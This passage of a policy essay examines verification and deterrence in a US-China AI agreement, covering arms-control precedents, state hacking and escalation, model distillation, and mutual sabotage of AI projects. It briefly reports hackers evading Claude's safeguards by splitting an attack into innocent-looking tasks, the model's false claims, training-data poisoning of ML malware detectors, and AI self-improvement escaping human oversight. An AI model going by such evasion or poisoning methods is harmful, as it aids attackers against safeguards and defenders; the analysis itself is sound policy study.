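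The scale is very different, however, because precise monitoring may require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be easier to vet but would make cheating easier. A device that could also switch chips off would be a far greater threat to its host.

### What the nuclear and biological treaties suggest

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that distant seismic instruments could show compliance, and had not ratified it. It preferred to use a cable buried near the explosive, which could have revealed details of the device beyond its explosive power. The two sides tried out the equipment together during the experiment.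 They signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year. Bucknall and colleagues credit such joint work with helping arms control to progress.

Under START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors visited missile and bomber bases. They could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design. These inspections fit Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because missiles are large and a count reveals little else.

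Access can still end when relations deteriorate, even if the inspection method is good. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a later treaty, in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Missiles had not become harder to count, but the theory can accommodate the suspension, since information about a country's forces is more dangerous when the state that holds it is arming the country's enemy.

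The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. It took well over a decade for an insider to expose much of the programme, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement in which a state may have less than a year to respond.

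In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. By that account, the protocol failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests, which are that inspections must reveal enough to detect cheating but not so much that they threaten the inspected state's security.

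The convention nevertheless does not fit the theory well, because the theory predicts no deal under such conditions. One explanation is that the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it thought it was giving up little and could sign without being confident of Soviet compliance. Inspections also might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment.

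Under an AI agreement, inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre much as they count missiles. Checking what those chips compute would be more like inspecting a biological laboratory, where legitimate and forbidden work look alike and much of what inspectors would see is commercially secret. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. This would probably be its hardest rule to verify, because such research could require only a few people and modest equipment.

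### Which research could rivals share?

Rivals could reduce the trade-off by developing better verification methods together before agreeing on limits. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of technical cooperation by asking whether each would advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance for sabotage. They judge verification research and shared protocols to be easier than shared infrastructure or joint work on testing models. They reasoned about the risks but did not measure them or compare the benefits.

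The parties can write a protocol without revealing much, because it records practices they already understand. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which would be useful for the US-Chinese alert channel. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner could misuse powerful computers or plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

Researchers test whether a model is dangerous by trying to draw out its full abilities, and the same techniques can help a rival improve its own models. Tests of hacking skills may also reveal what a government knows about its weak points. Bessent's plan to share testing methods is therefore one of the harder kinds of cooperation. The two governments could make it safer by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

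Verification research is itself risky because it may require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and because a partner could try to build in a flaw that would later let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. They also propose an international research cluster for testing ways of verifying computing. If the cluster ran only public models, American and Chinese engineers could install monitoring equipment and look for flaws in it without putting either country's secrets at risk.

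## Why do rivals hack each other, and does it lead to escalation?

A government that cannot send inspectors into a rival's data centres can still try to break into the computers there. Such an intrusion might reveal a secret training run that satellites would miss. But hackers also break in to steal, to prepare sabotage or to protect their own side. A state that finds an intruder often cannot tell which of these is the purpose, so it may respond to spying as if it were sabotage.

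### How defensive hacking can look like an attack

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the security dilemma to computer networks. Buchanan starts with the time needed to prepare a serious cyber operation. Hackers who want to damage a particular system must usually get into it secretly, learn how it works and write code to suit it, sometimes testing the code on a replica. The code may be of little use against anything else. A country can build a missile and choose a target later, but it needs access to the target while developing a cyber weapon. So even a government that only wants a deterrent, or a plan for a war it doesn't expect, has a reason to break in during peacetime.

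States also hack rivals to defend themselves. Buchanan describes a case from documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. Chinese hackers kept getting into American networks, so the NSA's defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA hackers entered five computers that the Chinese hackers used to launch operations, and found source code, new tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use such discoveries to block attacks before they arrived. An army would have to invade the rival's country to get the same warning.

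The victim of a defensive intrusion knows only that someone has entered its network. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped large numbers of computers at companies such as Sony and Saudi Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. The victim's government must therefore guess whether the intruder is spying, preparing for a contingency or starting an attack. Buchanan expects its guess to depend on how much it trusts the intruder, how important the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. If it assumes an attack has begun, it may strike first, even though neither state wanted a conflict.

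An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of network matters. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is preparing to disrupt its essential services. A rival with such plans would certainly break into both the foreign ministry's email and a water utility. A rival that only wanted information would break into the email 80 percent of the time, but into the water utility only 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, finding an intruder in the email raises the government's estimate to

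0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 12 percent,

while finding one in the water utility raises it to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 percent.

Spying on a foreign ministry is so common that a government learns almost nothing new from discovering it. In a crisis, though, the government might start from an estimate of 40 percent, and the same two discoveries would raise that to 45 and 93 percent. It would also have much less time to investigate.

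As a target for hacking, an AI laboratory is more like a foreign ministry than a water utility, because a rival has obvious reasons to spy on it. An intruder might be stealing a model's weights, looking for signs of a breakout, or preparing to disable the computers. Discovering the intruder would therefore do little to confirm or rule out whichever purpose the victim already suspected.

### Does machine learning give states more reason to break in?

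Hoffman (2021) argues in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* that machine learning could make both attackers and defenders more eager to look inside a rival's systems. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is about defences that learn from data, for example by studying many files until they can recognise malicious software.

Such a system can learn to rely on misleading features. Researchers found that certain sequences of characters made an antivirus product from Cylance more likely to classify a file as harmless. When they added these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 percent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had fixed the flaw. The researchers could study a commercial product, but a state that wanted to defeat a secret military system would probably have to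 steal the model or its training data, or tamper with the training. In one experiment, researchers altered 1 percent of a system's training data and could then get specially marked malicious files past it 97 percent of the time. An attacker can tamper with training only during development, so it has to be inside the rival's network well before any conflict.

Defenders can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but retraining a model to resist one deception may leave it open to another. Hoffman cites a team that defeated 13 defences previously found effective. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly. If a system catches 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of catching 500 in a row is less than 1 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A defender that cannot prepare for every deception may therefore hack its rival's network, the best place to find out which ones the rival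 has ready.

These intrusions would also frighten the victim more, because a government that discovered a hacker had copied its defensive model could not quickly tell whether the hacker had found a fatal flaw in it. An attack tailored to the model might stop working once the defender retrained it, so in a crisis the attacker would have a reason to strike before that happened.

Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. Attackers will often have an easier way in, such as a stolen password, in which case the model's flaws hardly matter. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. He found no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

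AI could weaken the first step of Buchanan's argument. If AI agents could find a way into a system and prepare an attack within days, a state would have less need to maintain hidden access for years. But its rival would also have fewer chances to discover the preparations, so neither side would necessarily be safer.

### What each side accuses the other of

#### Preparing to disrupt essential services

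The most serious American allegation is against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 advisory from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI and several partners, accuses the group of pre-positioning, which means keeping hidden access to a rival's systems to be able to disrupt them later. The US agencies had "high confidence" in this assessment. They had confirmed intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, and saw signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

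The agencies' evidence is mainly the hackers' behaviour. The group repeatedly stole login details but did little else, whereas a spy would normally copy documents. In one confirmed case the hackers reached a control system and could have moved to a second. Some victims were small organisations that provided critical services to larger ones or to important places. These intrusions look much more like the one at the water utility in the example than the one at the foreign ministry. Still, the agencies inferred that the hackers planned to use their access, and observed only the access itself.

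In August 2025, CISA and its partners described another Chinese campaign to keep long-term access to critical infrastructure, which overlapped with a group known as Salt Typhoon (CISA, 2025). This time they said the purpose was espionage. So investigators do not always treat a long intrusion as preparation for an attack, which counts against the strongest version of Buchanan's argument. But they reached these judgements after long investigations, and a government in a crisis might have only hours to decide.

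China has usually denied responsibility for such intrusions, blaming criminal groups or calling the claims exaggerated, according to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*. But the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. If that interpretation was right, China was using its access partly to threaten the United States with sabotage.

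China makes a similar accusation. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry claimed that the NSA stole information from staff members' phones in 2022, used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks, and tried to infiltrate a key timing system in 2023 and 2024. Banks, power companies, transport and the armed forces all rely on the centre. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists power cuts and failed space launches among the possible consequences of an attack on it.

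The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post. The US embassy in Beijing declined to address the specific accusations, according to TechInformed. The American case against Volt Typhoon is easier to assess, because the advisory contains many technical details and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined it. But these countries are all American allies, and much of the underlying evidence remains secret. The Chinese claim could still be true despite the lack of public evidence, since American hackers also enter Chinese systems, as in the NSA operation that Buchanan describes.

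#### Spying on governments and AI companies

On 26 August 2026 American authorities seized the web domains that two hacking platforms needed to work. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, and QTRouter disguised the origin of attacks by sending them through infected devices elsewhere. Officials blamed a group employed by a company in Nanjing and listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among its victims (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored Hackers*, 2026).

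*US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI's sworn statement names China's Ministry of State Security and its army as the main customers. One of the earliest cases, at NASA in 2019, was an attempt to exploit a weakness, so we can't tell from the list of victims alone how many organisations the hackers got into. A court authorised the seizures without a trial, so the attribution is still an allegation.

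The next day a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that the American statement lacked evidence. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Lin also complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation about the time centre. The article quotes an unnamed expert who says that a group called NightEagle operates from the United States, targets Chinese companies and institutions that work on AI and other advanced technology, and stole emails from one organisation for almost a year. Because these claims come from an anonymous expert in a state newspaper, the article is weak evidence that the hacking happened, though it is better evidence that Beijing wants its public to see China's AI industry as a target.

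Hackers also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* summarises the company's findings. The hackers got into a few of the targets, and Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They had to check its work repeatedly because it made false claims. Anthropic is a good source on the method because it could see how the hackers used its model, but outsiders are less able to check its claim that they were Chinese and state-sponsored.

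#### Copying models through their answers

A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking into a network, by sending the model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the companies had used several routes to gain unauthorised access and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk. The American models allegedly distilled included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

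The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, a much weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own efforts. The four companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Distillation matters for an agreement even if nobody considers it hacking, because it is one way for knowledge to spread from the leader, as knowledge does in Gan's model. Unless the agreement covered distillation, a follower could keep distilling the leader's models during a pause and narrow the gap without starting a large training run.

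### What happened after the 2015 pledge?

An agreement between the United States and China shows how hard promises about hacking are to check. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not prohibit ordinary espionage or provide for inspections, but the United States had some means of detecting and responding to such theft. In 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and officials were preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

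The security company FireEye, in *Redline Drawn* (2016), counted intrusions by 72 groups it suspected were based in China. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it. FireEye also credited Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington.

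But in October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating the pledge.

These findings can all be correct. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a shift from easily detected military units to more careful hackers would have looked like restraint. It also counted intrusions of every kind, but whether an intrusion broke the pledge depended on its purpose. Stealing a jet engine design is ordinary espionage if the design goes to the air force but a violation if it goes to an aircraft manufacturer, and one company may supply both. The timing suggests that China reduced some kinds of hacking for a while, partly because of American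 pressure, but the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the promise and how much from the pressure.

The September 2026 advisory shows another gap in the wording. A government might know about distillation without knowingly supporting it, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether paying for a model's answers counts as theft. A new agreement would be easier to check if it prohibited access to particular systems, whatever the intruder's purpose. Even then, the victim would have to identify the intruder, and each side would have to give up access it may consider essential to its defence.

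### Does hacking lead to escalation?

#### What the record shows

So far, the United States and China have responded fairly mildly to each other's hacking. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts the network behind QScan and QTRouter as the third Chinese botnet that American authorities have disrupted since December 2023. (A botnet is a group of infected devices under someone else's control.) He describes a cycle in which the Americans discover and disrupt a network, and the hackers rebuild. A sister of the first network has since more than doubled in size. Neither government has treated this cycle as a reason for war, and the September summit went ahead despite the August seizures and the distillation advisory.

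Broader data fit this pattern. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) found 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals were involved, and most incidents were limited in severity.

This is good evidence that hacking does not usually start wars, but it cannot show that the risk is small enough to ignore. If each dispute independently had a 6 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of no war in 45 disputes would be 0.94⁴⁵, or about 6 percent, so even a clean record could not confidently rule out a risk of that size. States also tend to avoid operations they expect to provoke a violent response, so the data mostly cover hacking that states thought was safe. The data also come from a time when AI agents could not yet carry out most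 of an attack.

#### What people say they would do

Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, surveyed members of the American public about hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying whether the attack used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were considerably less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

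So people seem to treat the use of a computer as a reason for restraint in itself. Political leaders might react differently, especially with secret intelligence and generals asking for a decision. The experiment also concerns attacks that have already happened, whereas Buchanan worries about an intrusion that might be the start of an attack.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes closer to that worry. In the study, 580 players, working in groups, acted as the leaders of a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The game had four versions, which varied whether the players' state had a cyber exploit that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether the players learned that their own system was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

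The researchers found no immediate push toward using nuclear weapons among players with a vulnerable system, which counts against the idea that fear of an intruder makes states strike first. The greater danger came from players who had an exploit, because they were too confident that it would work and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability instead encouraged players to let subordinates launch weapons without further approval, or to automate the decision, in case an attack cut off the leaders.

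These results change Buchanan's argument more than they refute it. In the games, the state that had broken in was often more dangerous than the state that feared an intruder. A government with hidden access to its rival's AI data centres might be similarly overconfident about disabling them. The move towards automation is also worrying, because it works against the 2024 declarations that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. But the players did not face the consequences of their decisions, and a game of a few hours cannot reproduce the suspicion that builds when a government spends weeks examining a real intrusion.

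#### Why restraint might continue or fail

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a collection of reviews of Buchanan's book, includes some reasons for restraint. In Nye's summary, Jon Lindsay argues that leaders may consider cyber operations too provocative early in a crisis and less useful than ordinary weapons later. Hacking would then give rivals a way to compete without fighting. Rebecca Slayton questions the common belief that attackers always have the advantage, one of the conditions that would worsen the dilemma. She thinks the advantage depends on who is attacking and who is defending.

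Nina Kollars emphasises that victims are often unsure whether a state was responsible. Some Chinese hackers, for example, worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening, and the FBI says that the company behind QScan and QTRouter also had customers outside the Chinese government. A government that suspects a criminal or a contractor may hesitate to punish a state.

On the other side, Hoffman cites Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who think that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and that the forces containing it may not last. They accept that hacking can sometimes release tension, but in a crisis, each side may believe that cyber weapons work best as a surprise, and may break into the other's military networks just in case. An old intrusion discovered then may look like the start of an attack.

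Most of the evidence for restraint comes from peacetime, while the strongest arguments for escalation concern a crisis. Routine hacking therefore seems unlikely to start a war between the United States and China, but this is weak reassurance about how either country would react if it found an intruder in its power grid during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Can spying make a rivalry safer?

Spying can also calm a rivalry by correcting false fears, such as the exaggerated American estimates of Soviet missiles before 1961. A state that is considering an AI agreement could benefit in the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is holding back, but needs to be two-thirds sure before it will do so too. If the rival were racing, its spies would notice half the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to

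0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75 percent,

and it can afford to restrain itself.

This works best if the rival never discovers the spies. If it does, it may conclude that the other side is preparing an attack and lose the confidence it needs to hold back. It might also plant false information for the spies to find, so an absence of warning signs would be weaker evidence of safety. Even accurate information may not reassure a government if it shows that the race is close. Hackers who can read about a rival's training runs may also be able to steal its best algorithms, which gives their own government a reason to race.

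To reduce some of these risks, Hoffman recommends that rival states clarify their intentions to each other and explore mutual limits on the most destabilising operations against machine learning systems. For example, they might agree not to tamper with each other's training data, while accepting that some spying will continue.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other remote methods that the other used to check compliance. Giving hackers the same protection would be much harder. A satellite that photographs a missile base can't damage it, but a hacker with enough access to read a data centre's records may also be able to change them or shut the computers down.

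## Would threats of sabotage hold both sides back?

A government with hidden access to its rival's AI data centres might be able to shut them down as well as spy on them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that this ability could discourage both sides from racing. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

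### The case for mutual sabotage

The argument starts from the fear Katzke and Futerman described, that a state with the only superintelligence could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces or lose control of the system. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that rivals could not trust a state's promises of peaceful use, so they would threaten to sabotage its project.

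They also think states are able to sabotage each other's AI projects. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a company down in the race.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A country only months ahead might then leave its rivals far behind. People would also oversee little of the work, which makes a loss of control more likely.

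Rivals would respond in steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation ladder from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Spying comes before all of these, because a state first has to find out what its rival is building. Starting with mild steps gives the target a chance to back down.

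Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several measures to keep this deterrence stable. Governments would discuss which developments would provoke sabotage and explain how they would respond. Companies would build data centres in rural areas so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, and would eventually let each other inspect those projects.

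The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for it. Suppose a first strike costs I, has a probability π of destroying the rival's arsenal, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs D. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth about 12 when π is 90 percent, but 910 when π is 10 percent. Each side can therefore wait safely as long as its own weapons would survive an attack. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM has to stop a project before it succeeds, and compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. But this makes the threat weaker, because a state that ignores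 MAIM may lose only some data centres, while one that ignores a nuclear threat risks destruction.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects as superintelligence approaches. They also advise states to keep those projects vulnerable, because they think a secretive and heavily defended race would be more dangerous. The prediction could be right even if the advice is bad. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether Hendrycks's paper was making a prediction or a recommendation, and assessed only the prediction.

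Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later estimated in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* how likely sabotage is to make the leading country back down. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

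The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that sabotage could easily happen without producing the stable standoff that MAIM's supporters want.

Little evidence suggests that MAIM describes the present. None of the hacking in the previous section was a known attempt to stop a rival's AI project, and MIRI asks why states have so far done little beyond export controls to slow each other's AI development. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, writes that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

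Delaney writes that whether states should follow the advice also depends on the harm a nuclear war would do, the chance that researchers can make superintelligence safe, and the value of a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get that pause.

### The conditions for deterrence

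MIRI tests MAIM against a checklist drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence. The main requirements are a red line that both sides recognise, the ability to see a rival cross it, the ability to stop the rival's project, and the will to act. Deterrence also requires each state to be confident that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back.

#### A red line both sides recognise

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps. MIRI expects "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney, in which a state makes a series of advances that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, and that this line leaves very little time to respond. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research,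 whether or not its developer intended that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. If talks fail to clarify a red line, an early act of sabotage can show the target that it has crossed one.

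They are right that a vague threat can work, but their example involves an event that both governments would notice immediately. With AI research, one government could think the line was still a year away while the other thought its rival had already crossed it. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, though both sides would have to give up some of AI's benefits.

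#### Seeing a rival cross it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's most substantial problem is that states can't easily see each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to see and may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model developed with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen American frontier AI laboratories, some with several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate.

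Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else, such as an attack on targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

MAIM also depends on AI progressing at a moderate speed. Delaney points out that if AI improved too suddenly, China might not notice in time, while if it improved slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

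Even with good intelligence, a state has to decide how much evidence is enough. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is about to pull ahead. The opposite mistake would be to miss a real breakthrough. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state examines 1,000 suspicious projects and 50 of them are real bids for dominance:

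| How easily the state raises an alarm | Real bids detected | Real bids missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| On moderate evidence | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| On weak evidence | 49 | 1 | 380 | 11% |

If missing a real bid is five times as bad as attacking a harmless project, a state should attack when it thinks the chance that a project is a real bid is more than one in six. It would then act on every alarm based on moderate evidence, even though two-thirds of those alarms would be false. The worse it would be to come second, the less evidence a state will want before it attacks.

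Each government can also work out that its rival reasons this way. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which a state that expects an attack decides to strike first, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to strike even earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point, but a policy of MAIM would also encourage both governments to prepare attacks. A government that has prepared one may be too confident that it will work, as the players with a cyber exploit were in the war games described in the previous section.

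#### Stopping the project

Some evidence supports the view of Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI projects are easy to disrupt. In 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, reported that all of America's leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes their claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Repairs could be slow because many of the parts come mostly or entirely from China.

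Outsiders cannot check much of this. Perrigo saw a redacted version of the report that left out the details of the $20,000 attack. The Harris brothers visited one company's data centre and also relied on conversations with officials, operators and former employees. They heard of one theft of intellectual property and one attempted attack that could have closed a facility for months, but the article does not identify the companies or the attackers. OpenAI said claims about its security appeared outdated. The report is reasonable evidence that security was poor in 2025, but weak evidence of how well an attack would work today. Stopping a national programme is also much harder than disabling one data centre.

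MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival's AI programme. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, so the defenders could switch off machines before an attack reached them all. In the policy exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

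Destroying a country's chips may not delay it for long. Suppose that its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, and that it has 100 units. If a rival destroys 90 of them but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country has 110 units after six months and 310 after a year, instead of the planned 400, which puts it only about two months behind. If the rival also keeps destroying 90 percent of all new chips, the country stays about 20 months behind, but its compute continues to grow. The delay would be longer if the attack frightened off investors or stopped the production of new chips.

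Better algorithms reduce the compute a project needs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) therefore think sabotage could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on what a sabotaged breakout is still worth. With Gan's payoffs, a 32 percent chance of sabotage deters a breakout if sabotage cuts the breakout's value from 3.2 to 1.0. If sabotage cuts the value only to 2.2, the chance must reach 70 percent. If a sabotaged breakout is still worth more than the 2.5 that mutual restraint brings, even certain sabotage will not deter it.

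Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend resources defending its project, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate would also show its rivals what it intended. Delaney adds that an attacker could hide malicious code in a model, or claim to have, and the owner might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. These are real advantages, but they would only delay the building of superintelligence.

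#### The will to act

A government may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage lacks credibility partly because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

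Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that sabotage can deter even when it is anonymous, because a state will hesitate to start a project that is likely to fail. Anonymity would lower the risk of retaliation, but it fits poorly with their suggestion that early sabotage can show a rival where the red line is. The rival learns very little from an unexplained malfunction, and openly claiming the attack invites a response.

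Better security could make it even harder for a rival to decide whether to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect laboratories to improve their defences, perhaps with large numbers of AIs that find and fix software flaws. If hackers and saboteurs could no longer get in, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. A mistaken strike might be as bad as missing a real bid for dominance, which would raise the confidence a rival needs that the bid is real from one in six to one in two. The same security would keep out the spies who might have provided that confidence. The rival would then have to tolerate the project or risk a nuclear war on poor evidence.

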